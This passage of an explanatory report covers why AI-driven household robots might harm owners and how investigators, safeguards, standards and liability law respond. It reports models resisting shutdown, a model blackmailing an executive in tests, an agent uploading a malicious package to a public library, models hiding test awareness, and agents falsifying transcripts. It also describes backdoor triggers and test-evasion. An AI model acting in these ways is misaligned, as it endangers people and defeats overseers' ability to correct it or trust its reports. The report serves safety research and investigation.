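The calculation describes a robot that compares expected scores and picks the highest. According to Clark, such a system must be able to rank any two outcomes, rank them consistently, and weigh uncertain results by their probabilities. Nobody has shown that today's language models meet these conditions. Whether the models in Schlatter and colleagues' study allowed a shutdown depended partly on where the instruction appeared, which is odd for a system that steadily pursues one aim.

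Supporters of the argument reply that the behaviour only has to come close to maximising. Thornley writes of agents that act as if they want something, and leaves open whether they really do. A more practical reply is that the agents in the persistence experiments broke rules to finish their tasks, whether or not they were maximising anything, and that a robot that blocks its off switch only on some days is still dangerous.

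The objection does limit the calculation, which shows when resistance would benefit a system but not how often a real system would resist. Clark concedes that the direction of an incentive is not enough to predict behaviour without its size. He also cites another philosopher, J. Dmitri Gallow, who asked what an agent with randomly chosen desires would tend to do. Gallow found some bias towards keeping options open, but concluded that people should not consider such an agent more likely than not to act to preserve itself.

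### What the theorems assume

Some researchers have tried to prove that capable systems will tend to resist shutdown. Alexander Turner and colleagues showed in 2021 that, in simplified environments with certain symmetries, most possible rewards make it best to keep options open, and being switched off leaves a system with none. Suppose a robot could end up in any of six states, one of which is "off". If somebody assigns six different rewards to those states at random, "off" has only a one-in-six chance of getting the highest.

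Thorstad objects that makers do not choose rewards by shuffling them, so counting shuffles is weak evidence about any particular robot. He also imagines replacing the single "off" state with a large network of harmless states in which the robot can only count sheep. By the same counting, most robots would enter the network and stay there. If that is true, makers have an easy fix. If it is absurd, because any sensible system would treat counting sheep much like being off, then counting states is a poor guide to behaviour.

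A later theorem about trained systems, by Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár, assumes that a system is equally likely to learn any reward that fits its training, however strange that reward is in new situations. Thorstad, in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (June 2026), compared this to supposing that somebody who has learned not to steal garden snakes is as likely as not to steal an albino one. Present models are not perfect in new situations, but they do much better than that. He accepts a related worry, that current training may include too few requests to shut down, and thinks adding more would be sensible.

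Clark answers that his own version needs no counting, because a goal that takes time to achieve is harder to achieve after a shutdown. That is true, but it supports only the second premise. None of these theorems measures the penalty, which reflects how heavily a trained robot weighs its owner's wishes or safety.

### From some resistance to catastrophe

Writers who fear that AI could threaten humanity use this argument to answer the objection that people could switch a misbehaving system off. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* sets out the experimental version of their case in three steps. Some leading systems already resist shutdown in some situations. Without substantial intervention, some future systems probably will too. Some of those will therefore resist shutdown when their actions would lead to catastrophe.

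Thorstad criticizes the third step and does not expect opponents to dispute the first two. Palisade's software experiment was a single study of one kind of task, and the models harmed nobody by continuing. When models received a clear instruction, most of the remaining resistance came from Grok 4, which still resisted in 72% of trials, compared with 2% for OpenAI's o3 and none for GPT-5. He adds that people would be unlikely to ask a system to stop in the middle of a catastrophe without saying why, and that a system with any concern for human welfare would take the request as a sign of danger.

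This is a strong reply to the claim about catastrophe, but it offers an owner less comfort. Thorstad compares AI systems with his dog, which does not always do what he wants "but he will not eat me". Some dogs do bite, though, and an owner's fear of being hit by a robot in the kitchen depends only on the first two steps of the argument. The percentages are for an instruction in the user's message, and putting the instruction in the system prompt worked less well.

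Thorstad also warns that exaggerated fears can lead to worse machines. Building on Thornley's work, one group trained simple agents to have no preference between running for a longer or a shorter time. In a small grid game, an agent could press a button that gave it more moves to collect coins. The trained agents pressed it only about half the time, and Thorstad shows that this would remain the ideal behaviour under their training however many coins were at stake. A household robot built on this principle might be as likely to let its battery run out halfway through the dishes as to recharge and finish. Nobody knows how often ordinary robots would resist being switched off, so it is unclear whether owners should accept this drawback.

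### Hatred and revenge

None of the mechanisms above involves resentment, the usual motive of robots that turn on people in films. The robot that loads insulin into the dishwasher is pursuing a goal that has nothing to do with its owner. In the calculation, the robot blocks the switch because this makes it more likely to finish. Hurting the owner more than that requires would add to the penalty without adding to the score. Revenge makes even less sense, because hitting the owner after she has switched the robot off and on again cannot recover the lost task.

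In *Knowing When to Stop*, the agents tried the proper fixes before making unsafe requests, which also suggests that they bore their users no ill will. Clark even argues that a system with a strong reason to avoid human control may do so without harming anyone, for example by making itself indispensable. The owner of such a robot might find it very pleasant and never feel able to turn it off.

Imitation is the cause most like the films, because language models are trained on text that includes stories of revenge. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) describes patterns of activity inside one of the company's models that correspond to concepts such as anger, calm and desperation, and that influence what the model does. The research does not establish whether the model feels anything. In the blackmail test, an early version of the model blackmailed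 an executive in 22% of trials. Moderately strengthening the anger pattern made blackmail more common, but when the pattern was strengthened further, the model revealed the executive's affair to the whole company and so lost its leverage.

That is the nearest thing to spite in any of these experiments, and it appeared only when researchers deliberately strengthened the pattern. The patterns mostly reflect the text the model is processing at the moment and do not track a mood over time, so a model has little means of holding a grudge, although a robot that saves notes about past arguments could bring those arguments back into the text it processes. Without such intervention, the pattern that rose was desperation, which grew stronger as a deadline approached or a coding test kept failing and weakened once the model found a way to cheat.

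## How can an investigator tell initiative from malfunction?

An investigator can test whether a robot's behaviour depends on a goal, even though they cannot see the goal itself. If a robot arm hit its owner while reaching for a pan, moving the pan should change the arm's path, whereas a bad elbow sensor would give the same wrong reading wherever the pan was. AI researchers have used this idea to define agents and intention, and both definitions suggest tests an investigator could run.

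### What makes something an agent

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents roughly as systems that would change how they act if their actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit is an agent, because it would choose another price if it learned customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would stay where it was if the pipe were wider.

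Their worked example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The mouse can set off left or right, but the floor is icy and it slips the opposite way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. If the mouse sets off to the right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

and if it sets off to the left, the chance is 0.30. If somebody reverses the two probabilities for the cheese, a mouse that learns of the change will go left. A clockwork toy that always runs right does as well as the mouse at first, but it keeps running right after the change.

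The mouse has to know about the change, and the same applies to a robot in a kitchen. If the robot cannot detect that a person has moved, it will not adjust, whatever its goal, so an investigator must also check what its cameras picked up.

Whether a system meets the definition also depends on where the investigator draws its boundary. A thermostat alone is not an agent, because it would go on switching the heater as before if somebody rewired the heater to cool the room. The thermostat together with its designers is an agent, because the designers would have built it differently had they known the heater would cool the room. Kenton and colleagues treat most systems trained by reinforcement learning the same way. After training, the system's parameters are fixed and it generally cannot adapt, but the training process could have produced a different system.

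By that standard, many household robots are partly agents. A robot that plans with a language model can respond without retraining when told that the dishwasher is broken, though its balance network may keep reacting as before. An investigator therefore has to ask whether the movement that hurt the owner would have changed in response to new information.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) objects that the method of Kenton and colleagues relies on an undefined distinction between ordinary variables and the "mechanisms" that govern them. Researchers can find an agent when they include mechanisms in their diagram of a situation, but none when they leave them out. The paper also calls the method theoretical rather than practical. The objection is a good reason not to use the method to certify that a machine is an agent, but an investigator can still change the effects of an action and watch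 whether the action changes.

### What makes an outcome intended

A robot with a goal can still cause harm that plays no part in the goal. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, offer a way to separate the results an agent acts for from its side effects. In their simplest version, an agent that does *a* intends an outcome *o* if some other action *a′* would have been just as good for it, had *a′* been guaranteed to bring about *o* too. In symbols,

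value of *a* ≤ value of *a′* with *o* guaranteed

For example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. If he were certain to get the money anyway, he would have no reason to start the fire, so he intended to get the money. If the car were certain to burn anyway, he would still want to start the fire, so he did not intend to destroy it.

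The same test works on the kitchen robot whose reward has no penalty for touching people. Pushing past the cook scores 1, and waiting four seconds for her to move scores 0.6. If the worktop were cleared at once even when the robot waited, waiting would also score 1, so the robot intended to clear the worktop quickly. If the cook were hit even when the robot waited, waiting would still score only 0.6, so the robot did not intend to hit her.

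The blow is still unprompted harm, even though the robot did not intend it. If she had been reaching for the off switch and the robot had pushed her hand away, it would have intended the push, because keeping her hand off the switch would have been a step in its plan. Ward and colleagues reach the same conclusion about a coffee-fetching robot that resists being switched off. The robot that pushed her hand away would have meant to stop her, but not to hurt her.

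Investigators rarely know what a robot values, so Ward and colleagues add a version of their test that uses only behaviour. The tester guarantees the outcome and checks whether the system acts differently. They tried this on GPT-4, an OpenAI language model. When told to make a user say "banana", GPT-4 kept steering the conversation towards the fruit. It did not do this when the user's opening message already contained the word, but it still did when the message contained "apple" instead. By this test, GPT-4 intended the user to say "banana" and did not intend them to say "apple".

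Another trial shows how the test can go wrong when changing one sentence changes several things at once. GPT-4 translated a French text that contained instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the researchers added that the user already knew how to make it. Ward and colleagues point out that the added sentence also named the explosive, so it may have alerted the model to what it was translating or made it put more weight on avoiding harm. The refusal therefore doesn't show that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives.

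### Consistent errors and scattered errors

Repeating an event many times can show whether a system makes the same mistake each time. Suppose a robot should put a cup on a mark. If it always puts the cup 3 centimetres to the left, its error is all *bias*, the distance between its average result and the right one. If it puts the cup 3 centimetres to the left half the time and 3 centimetres to the right the other half, its average is exactly right and its error is all *variance*, the scatter around the average. The average squared error is 9 in both cases, and in general

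error = bias² + variance

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, used this split to ask how capable AI systems will fail. A system that steadily pursues a wrong goal should produce mostly bias, while one that does something different and senseless each time should produce mostly variance, and its failures would look more like industrial accidents.

Researchers gave models from 2025, including Anthropic's Sonnet 4 and two OpenAI models, science questions, coding jobs and questions about AI safety, usually running each item at least 30 times. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. Longer answers to the same question were also more scattered, so the difficulty of the questions doesn't fully explain this pattern. Model size had a less consistent effect. In one family of models, the errors of larger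 models were more consistent on easy questions and more scattered on the hardest, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced systems working on complex tasks will probably fail in inconsistent ways that serve no stable goal. However, their tasks had clear right answers, and they believe the models' training rewarded roughly the right thing. When training rewards the wrong thing, they expect bias, meaning consistent error, to dominate. An example is a robot that earns points for clearing worktops and loses none for hitting people.

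In the post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, the blogger RobertM objects that the measure counts a broken model that always gives the same answer as perfectly "coherent". Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's researchers, agreed. Another member of the team accepted that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name, and that some of the writing had overstated what the results mean for AI safety.

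An investigator therefore can't identify the cause of an error from whether it shows bias or scatter. A bent elbow sensor produces the same wrong swing every time, which is bias without any goal. A race condition, like the one in the Therac-25 radiation machine, produces scatter, but so might a robot that only occasionally settles on a harmful plan. *The Hot Mess Paper Conflates Three Distinct Failure Modes* argues that even the scattered errors have at least three distinct causes, each needing a different fix.

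This measure will always make rare harm look scattered. Suppose a replay scores 1 if the robot hits someone and 0, the correct result, if it does not. A robot that hits someone in 20 of 100 replays has an average score of 0.2, so its squared bias is 0.04 and its variance is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. Variance makes up 80% of the error whether a loose wire or a plan causes the blows.

### Two robots, 20 blows each

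Suppose a white robot and a grey robot, in different homes, have each hit an owner who was reaching for a pan. The investigators first disconnect both robots from the internet and copy everything in their memory and storage, because a restart can erase malicious software that exists only in memory, and an automatic update can replace the software that was running. Then they rebuild each kitchen from the robot's recordings, put a padded dummy in the owner's place and repeat her request 100 times. Each robot strikes the dummy 20 times.

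The investigators shift the dummy half a metre to the left. The white robot's arm swings through the same space, now empty, in 21 of 100 replays. The grey robot's arm takes a new route to the pan, over the dummy's shoulder instead of across its forearm, and hits the dummy in 18. The investigators then put the pan in the sink before the replay starts, so that the grey robot's apparent goal is already met. Its arm stays still in all 100 replays, while the white robot's arm swings in 20. Only the grey robot's movement depends on the pan. An arm that followed the dummy around the room and ignored the pan would be more alarming than either, because it would suggest that somebody had chosen the person as its target.

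The investigators also check what the grey robot had detected. Its vision model labelled the dummy's arm as part of a person before 17 of the 20 original blows. If the model had missed the arm every time, the robot would have been pursuing its goal with no information that anyone was in the way, and the cause would be a fault in its vision.

**Comparing and reinstalling the software.** Before erasing anything, the investigators compare each robot's files with the maker's copy and find no unexplained differences. They then reinstall the clean software. The white robot strikes in 19 of 100 replays and the grey robot in 20, so neither damaged files nor software added by an intruder explains the blows. When the investigators replace the white robot's elbow sensor, it strikes in none of 100 replays. If its true rate were still 20%, the chance of that would be 0.8^100, or about 1 in 5 billion.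 A fall from 20 blows to 12 would have been much less convincing, since luck alone would produce a difference that large about one time in eight.

Reinstalling the software may also erase the robot's map of the house, its owner's settings and any notes it has saved about her preferences. It is safer to replace the programs first and run the replays, then erase the saved data and run the replays again.

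**Investigators can check the logs for outside commands.** In the grey robot's logs, every movement follows from a plan that its own language model produced after the request to clear the worktop. A command from an unknown device would point to an attack. Misuse is harder to detect, because a command from an estranged husband's phone would appear as an ordinary login. Investigators could identify the account from the log, but they would still have to find out who was holding the phone.

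**Varying the request.** The grey robot strikes 20 times when investigators ask it to "tidy the counter", but only once when they ask it to clear the worktop and wait while anyone is using it. The white robot, tested before its repair, strikes about as often whatever they say. A clearer request can prevent most of the grey robot's blows. Google DeepMind similarly found that a clearer instruction stopped a model from resisting shutdown. This does not mean that the owner caused the blow by asking badly, since people do not normally have to tell a helper not to hit them.

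The table lists what each result would suggest if it were the only evidence.

| Test | Fault | Attack or misuse | Unprompted harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move the person | Arm repeats its old path | Arm follows the person | Arm finds a new route to the pan |
| Put the pan in the sink first | Arm still swings | Arm still goes for the person | Arm stays still |
| Compare files with the maker's copy | Random damage, a half-finished update, or no difference | Added or altered programs, or no difference if the attacker used a valid login | No difference |
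| Reinstall clean software | Blows stop if files were damaged, continue if the hardware or design is defective | Blows stop if an intruder had altered the software | Blows continue |
| Check the logs | Sensor readings that contradict one another | Commands from an unknown device or an unexpected person | Commands that follow from the robot's own plan |
| Vary the request | No change | Blows depend on an irrelevant word or object | Blows fall when the request puts people first |

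### A backdoor can pass for initiative

The grey robot's results do not rule out an attack. A backdoor planted in the training data can also make a robot pursue a goal, find new routes to it and keep trying. Reinstalling the software would not remove the backdoor, because the maker's copy would contain it too.

The best clue is that the robot's behavior depends on something that should not matter. To find it, the investigators could remove half the objects from the kitchen, run the replays, and keep halving whichever group makes the robot strike. With 200 objects, finding a single trigger would take about eight rounds, or 800 replays at 100 per round. The method fails if the trigger is a combination of objects, or a word that nobody thinks to repeat.

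Finding that a red mug sets off the blows would not prove that anyone planted the connection. The robot could have learned to hurry when it detected a red mug if red mugs happened to appear in the demonstrations where people worked fastest. To tell a planted trigger from an accidental one, the investigators would need the training data, which the maker holds.

### Stated reasons

Many robots that plan with a language model produce written reasoning, but that reasoning may not reveal the motive. In July 2026, Anthropic first described how its models had attacked real organisations during hacking exercises. It judged the incidents closer to operational failures because the models had kept writing that the internet around them was simulated. After a longer investigation, it withdrew that judgment and wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what a model believed based on the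 model's own statements.

The investigators replayed the worst incident, in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library and 15 outside systems installed it. They showed fresh copies of the model each piece of evidence separately, and the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly made that judgment in about 1% of its actions. The investigators also restarted the model from points in the middle of the incident with edited evidence. When they strengthened the signs that the internet was real just before the model committed to the upload, the share of runs in which it acknowledged that the internet was real rose from about 11% to 88%. It went ahead with the upload in about 45% of runs either way.

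Only an unambiguous statement that the target was on the public internet stopped the model from uploading the package by the original route. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards whatever let it continue, but found no evidence that the model was aware of misleading anyone.

Reruns also showed that a model can behave well by chance. Another Anthropic model had stopped its attack when it realised that the target was real, but in most reruns it carried on. An investigator with only the original record would have judged that model far safer than it was.

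*Why did my model do that*, a study of how to diagnose odd behaviour in language models, measured the gap between models' stated and actual reasons. The model Kimi K2.5 had to improve a company's email to investors, and found a file revealing that the company's main client used the company's product to watch and target an ethnic minority. It added warnings to the email in 65% of runs. When the researchers replaced the file's contents with mundane material, the rate fell to 0%, so the information about surveillance had prompted the warnings.

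When asked to justify its edits, the model cited protecting investors in every case and ethical concerns in 84%. Yet removing the ethical content cut the warnings to 35%, about three times the effect of removing any other single factor. The self-reports still had some value, because the model put human rights first when it had to rank its motives. The researchers recommend using the model's reasoning to form hypotheses about the cause, then testing them by changing the situation.

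### Behaviour under test

A model may act differently when it detects a test. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80% of the time but mentioned this in only 2.3% of interactions. Apollo Research (2026) warns that a model capable of deception could appear harmless in a test and behave differently in use.

A robot could respond differently to a padded dummy without any deception. Its vision model might label the dummy as furniture, so the arm would pass much closer to it than to a person, making the robot look more dangerous than it is. The robot might also have learned to be careful around laboratory equipment. Investigators can avoid part of this problem by disconnecting the motors and feeding the robot's software the original camera images. This reproduces the moment of decision, but only until the robot chooses a different movement.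 After that, the recorded images no longer match what its cameras would have captured.

### Cases with two causes

Some investigations will find more than one cause, however good the evidence. Suppose a third robot has a smeared camera and a tendency to push harder when it meets resistance. It strikes in 20 of 100 replays. With a clean lens, it strikes in 4. With a dirty lens but an instruction to stop at any contact, it strikes in 5. Cleaning the lens prevents 80% of the blows, and the instruction prevents 75%. These add up to more than 100% because most of the blows needed both causes, so it makes no sense to call the event 80% malfunction.

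In Anthropic's incidents, a misconfiguration connected the exercises to the real internet, and Anthropic believes nothing would have happened without it. The models then recklessly used that connection to carry out attacks. In tests that recreated parts of the incidents, two newer models committed the harmful acts about 30% of the time, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5 in one of the tests. Because the rate differed between models, the misconfiguration alone does not explain the harm.

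Testing one change at a time can hide such combinations. In the email study, moving the client from Myanmar to Sweden made little difference at first. Once the researchers removed the other main reasons for a warning, the same change cut the warning rate from 19% to 3%.

### Recorders for robots

These tests all depend on good records of the original event. In 2017 the roboticist Alan Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka proposed that robots carry an "ethical black box", modelled on an aircraft's flight recorder, that continuously stores sensor data and the robot's internal state. Winfield and others later drafted an open standard for such recorders in social robots. After the break-in at Hugging Face, METR called for companies to log AI agent incidents systematically and investigate the "motives" behind the worst ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident,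 METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

A useful recorder for a household robot would store the camera images, the joint readings, the source of every command and the version of each program. It would also store the words the robot heard, its language model's output and the movement command that followed, because Huang and colleagues found failures at each of those steps. If the model chooses among possible outputs at random, the recorder should save the random numbers so that an investigator can reproduce the choice.

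Storage is not a serious obstacle. Suppose a humanoid has 30 joints and records three 4-byte values for each of them 1,000 times a second. That comes to 0.36 megabytes a second, and compressed video from several cameras might add 2.5. Half an hour would take up

(0.36 + 2.5) × 1,800 ≈ 5,150 megabytes

or about 5 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory card.

Protecting the records from falsification is harder. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that agents in the Hugging Face incident had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, all on a small scale. A robot's main computer should therefore be able to add entries to the recorder but not edit or delete them. A hijacked computer could still send the recorder false data, as Stuxnet did to the control systems of a nuclear plant. A recorder with its own motion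 sensor would at least reveal that the arm had moved when the joint readings showed it at rest.

Part of the evidence may also be outside the robot. If its language model runs on the maker's server, the maker has to preserve the version that was running at the time of the event, or nobody can repeat it. Otherwise, if an owner reports an injury a month later, investigators might test a newer version that wasn't involved.

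A recorder in the Saratov shop robot could have shown whether anyone was steering it when it moved towards the customer. In a home, a recorder would also film the family in their kitchen and record their conversations. It could limit the intrusion by overwriting its data every half hour and saving it only after a collision or an emergency stop, but it would then lose evidence of a blow too gentle, or a plan too slow, to trigger a save.

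## What protects an owner, and who is liable when protection fails?

A recorder helps only after a robot has hit somebody. Among the safeguards that might prevent the blow, a limit built into the robot's body works whether the cause is a broken sensor, an intruder, an estranged husband or the robot's own plan. Most software safeguards cover only one or two of these four causes.

### Slow, light and soft

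The force of a blow depends on the arm's speed, the masses that collide and the stiffness of the contact. If the contact behaves like a spring, the peak force is

F = v√(mk)

where v is the speed, m is the effective mass of the arm and the head together, and k is the stiffness. With a mass of 2 kilograms and a stiffness of 50,000 newtons per metre, an arm moving at 1 metre per second hits with about 316 newtons, roughly the weight of a ten-year-old child. At a quarter of that speed the force is 79 newtons. A soft covering that cuts the stiffness to a quarter halves the force again, to about 40.

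None of these quantities depends on why the arm moved. That is why Sinha and colleagues, who expect some control failures whatever the designers do, recommend soft materials.

A speed limit works against every cause of dangerous movement only if software cannot change it. A limit stored as a setting is weaker, because a flipped bit or an intruder with root access can raise it. A motor too weak to exceed the limit has neither problem. A separate safety circuit that the main computer cannot reprogram is almost as secure, and it can allow more speed when nobody is nearby.

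A robot too weak to hurt anyone may also be too weak to lift a full casserole dish. A force limit also does not prevent harm that takes hardly any force, such as when a robot unlocks the front door for a stranger. Barez gives the example of pouring from a kettle, where the same movement can fill a mug or scald a child's hand.

### Keeping away and stopping

Barez wants robots to have a physical emergency brake and zones around people that the robots' arms cannot enter. Both should work even when the AI is wrong.

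The zone has to be large. The arm in the earlier example, moving at 1 metre per second, travels 35 centimetres in the 0.45 seconds it takes to stop. An owner reaching towards it at the same speed covers 45 centimetres in that time, so the zone would have to extend 80 centimetres, and the two could hardly share a worktop. If the arm moves at a quarter of the speed, the zone shrinks to about 37 centimetres, 30 of which allow for the owner's movement. A robot that helps someone out of a chair cannot keep any distance, so it has to rely on limits to its force.

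A keep-out zone also depends on detecting people. Simple sensors on their own circuit can keep the zone working when the robot's planning software is wrong or hijacked. But a robot cannot avoid a person its sensors cannot detect, such as a child behind an open cupboard door.

An emergency stop works against all four causes if pressing it directly cuts power to the motors. A button that only sends a message to software can fail, as the one on the robot dog sometimes did. Someone also has to reach the button in time, which is unlikely if the robot makes a single fast swing but realistic if it keeps pushing.

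Stopping a two-legged robot is harder. A factory arm can have brakes that engage when the power fails, but a humanoid without power falls over. A 32-kilogram robot, about the weight of a Unitree G1, with its centre of mass 0.7 metres above the floor, releases

32 × 9.8 × 0.7 ≈ 220 joules

as it falls, while a 2-kilogram arm moving at 1 metre per second carries 1 joule. Only part of that energy would go into a person underneath. Even so, an owner who presses the button while the robot is leaning over her might make things worse.

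The robot could crouch before it switches off, but that requires working balance software, which may be the part that has failed. A sensible compromise is a separate timer that gives the robot a second or two to crouch and then cuts the power, whatever the software is doing. A wide wheeled base avoids most of the risk of falling.

### Updates, logins and tests

The signature on an update is a code that the maker computes from the file with a secret key. The robot checks the signature with a matching public key and rejects the file if the check fails. An intruder who alters the file cannot produce a valid signature without the secret key, so signing protects against deliberate changes as well as accidental damage. Like a checksum, it does not protect against a defect or a backdoor in the maker's version.

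Closing unused network connections gives attackers fewer ways into the robot. But the flaw that exposed thousands of DJI vacuum cleaners was in the company's servers, so owners could not have fixed it by changing settings at home. To stop a husband who has a valid login, an owner needs to be able to see every account that can command the robot and remove any of them immediately.

Testing how a model behaves can reveal harmful requests it would carry out and harmful plans it might make unprompted. The AI-controlled robots that Barez and colleagues tested refused openly violent commands but accepted disguised dangerous requests, so a test that uses only open commands can make a robot seem safer than it is. Rare behaviour is also slow to rule out. To be 95% confident that a robot does serious harm in fewer than one chore in a million, a maker needs about 3 million chores without serious harm.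 At 20 chores a day, one robot would take about 410 years, and 1,000 robots would take 150 days. A major update to the model could make the result obsolete.

Sinha and colleagues add that real-world testing for danger is itself dangerous, so makers must rely largely on simulations and question-and-answer tests. They recommend combining these with a smaller number of physical trials and continuing to evaluate robots after release.

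| Safeguard | Fault | Attack | Misuse | Unprompted harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak motors, soft covering | Reduces injury | Reduces injury | Reduces injury | Reduces injury |
| Keep-out zone with its own sensors | Yes | Yes, if intruders cannot alter it | Yes | Yes |
| Stop button that cuts power | Yes, if someone reaches it | Yes, if someone reaches it | Yes, if someone reaches it | Yes, if someone reaches it |
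| Signed updates, closed network access | Damaged files only | Many routes, but not all | No | No |
| Control over accounts | No | Stolen logins | Former users | No |
| Testing the model's conduct | Some | Rarely finds a backdoor | Some | Some |

### Standards that stop short of the home humanoid

Makers and test laboratories check robots against common safety standards, the main ones published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). ISO 10218 covers industrial robots, and The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025) announced its revision that February. The new edition includes guidance on how hard a robot may press or strike a person working beside it, and adds cybersecurity requirements. However, BSI, the British standards body, notes that ISO 10218 does not address the risks of robots that move around.

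ISO 13482 covers personal care robots, including those that do chores, but it is 12 years old and ISO is updating it. IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026) reports that Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher, sharply criticizes the proposed update because it addresses how makers identify hazards and assess risks but sets no limits, proposes no test methods and has no means of enforcement. The lack of limits and tests is a serious weakness, because two makers could both follow the standard and sell robots that hit with very different force. The complaint about enforcement is less fair, since enforcing safety rules is the job of governments.

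Neither standard was written with falling humanoids in mind. The engineering association IEEE (2025) reported that most robot standards assume a machine that is fixed in place or stable when it stands still. Robotics 24/7's *Rethinking robotic safety* lists balance recovery and falls among the hazards that do not fit existing categories.

ISO is drafting a standard, ISO 25785-1, for robots that balance actively. *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built*, by Novanta, a company in the working group, dates the start of the work to July 2025 and describes a three-year timeline, which would end in mid-2028. But the draft covers only workplaces that exclude the public, so it would not apply to an owner's humanoid at home. ISO refers makers of household robots to other standards, such as ISO 13482, which predates today's home humanoids.

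China may be ahead. Robot Today's *Standards and Regulations* describes it as the only country with a complete national standard for humanoids.

### European rules for machines and software

The EU's Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027. Its section on "protection against corruption" requires that connecting another device to a machine, directly or remotely, not lead to a hazardous situation. According to Industrial Vehicle Technology International's *What the new cyber security regulations mean for OEMs*, makers must also protect safety functions so that a cyberattack cannot disable, bypass or manipulate them. For a kitchen robot, this would mean that an intruder who took over the planner could not switch off the system that stops the arm near people.

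The regulation also addresses unprompted harm. A machine whose behaviour develops by itself must stay within its defined task and movement space, and software that performs a safety function must record its decisions. Makers keep those records for a year so they can show them to national authorities, not to owners.

IBF Solutions' *Joint industry statement on MR requirements* reports that makers of construction, garden and other machinery asked to postpone the cybersecurity rules until 11 December 2027, citing missing technical standards and costs of more than €1 million per platform. They also asked for at least two more years for the AI rules, but dropped that request in March 2026. Europe's trade union confederation opposed any delay. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the machinery law in July 2026, left the January date unchanged. *How the EU Machinery Regulation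 will affect your business*, from the Swedish research institute RISE, still gave that date in the autumn.

The July law did move some AI requirements. By 2 August 2028, rules for high-risk AI in machines will be set under machinery law instead of the EU's AI Act, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026). They cover AI with a safety function, which the July law describes as AI that its provider intends to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. A vision model that stops the arm near a person has such a function. A planner that decides how to clear the worktop might not, although it could just as easily cause an injury.

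It is also unclear how many home robots the Machinery Regulation covers, because it excludes household appliances that already fall under EU rules for electrical or radio equipment. That exclusion probably applies to robot vacuums, and a maker might argue that it also applies to a humanoid that does housework.

The Cyber Resilience Act avoids that problem because it covers almost any product with digital elements. Since 11 September 2026, makers have had to report actively exploited flaws and severe security incidents to the authorities, according to the European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026). A flaw that researchers have only demonstrated, like those in Unitree's robots, would not trigger this duty. The Brussels Times' *EU unveils guidance for businesses to tackle sweeping new cybersecurity demands* gives December 2027 as the deadline for full compliance, which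 includes security throughout a product's life. A robot sold in December 2026 predates most of these duties, though cybersecurity rules for internet-connected radio equipment have applied since 2025.

### Claiming against a maker in Europe

An owner who is hurt anyway can try to recover her losses from the maker. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces rules from 1985 and covers products that reach the EU market from 9 December 2026. Robots sold earlier stay under the old rules, but a later update that substantially changes one may bring it under the new rules.

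The owner has to prove that the robot was defective, that she suffered harm, and that the defect caused the harm, but she does not have to show that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public may reasonably expect or that the law requires.

Software now counts as a product in its own right, whether it runs on the robot or on a remote server, and the provider of an AI system counts as a manufacturer. An owner might therefore claim against both the company that built the robot and the company that supplied its language model.

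Under the directive, a manufacturer can be liable for harm caused by behaviour a product learns after sale. Courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning when they decide whether it was defective. The European Union's explanatory text states that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour "should remain liable for behaviour that causes harm".

Makers could previously defend themselves by showing that a defect probably arose after the sale. They lose that defence when the defect comes from software they still control, including any they can update, or from a missing security update. A maker that supplied the update can still defend itself if the owner did not install it.

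An individual could find it hopeless to prove a defect in a network with billions of numbers, so the directive eases the burden. If the owner's claim is plausible, a court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the maker refuses. The court must also presume a defect after an obvious malfunction, or when the robot breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of injury, for example by lacking a log that the law requires. If the case is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, the owner needs to show only that a defect is likely. The maker can contest any of these presumptions.

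These rules help an owner who cannot tell why her robot hit her. A broken elbow sensor and a learned tendency to push past people can both be defects, so she may win her case without proving which one made the robot hit her.

The directive covers only physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and loss of personal data. It does not cover invasion of privacy on its own, so owners whose vacuum cleaners exposed their homes would need to rely on other laws. Each country must also pass legislation to put the directive into effect. In June 2026, Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* listed one country that had done so, Hungary, and ten with drafts. Ireland had still published no draft on 4 December, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). If a country is late, an owner there generally cannot rely on the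 directive itself against a private company, though courts should interpret existing law in line with it as far as they can.

Britain is considering a similar change. The Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) reports that the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, proposed in October to treat software and AI as products. The commission's final report is due in late 2027.

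### The American difference

Product liability in the United States is mostly state law. Courts commonly distinguish three kinds of defect: a unit that departs from its design, an unsafe design, and inadequate instructions or warnings. The maker is usually liable for the first kind however careful it was, much as in Europe.

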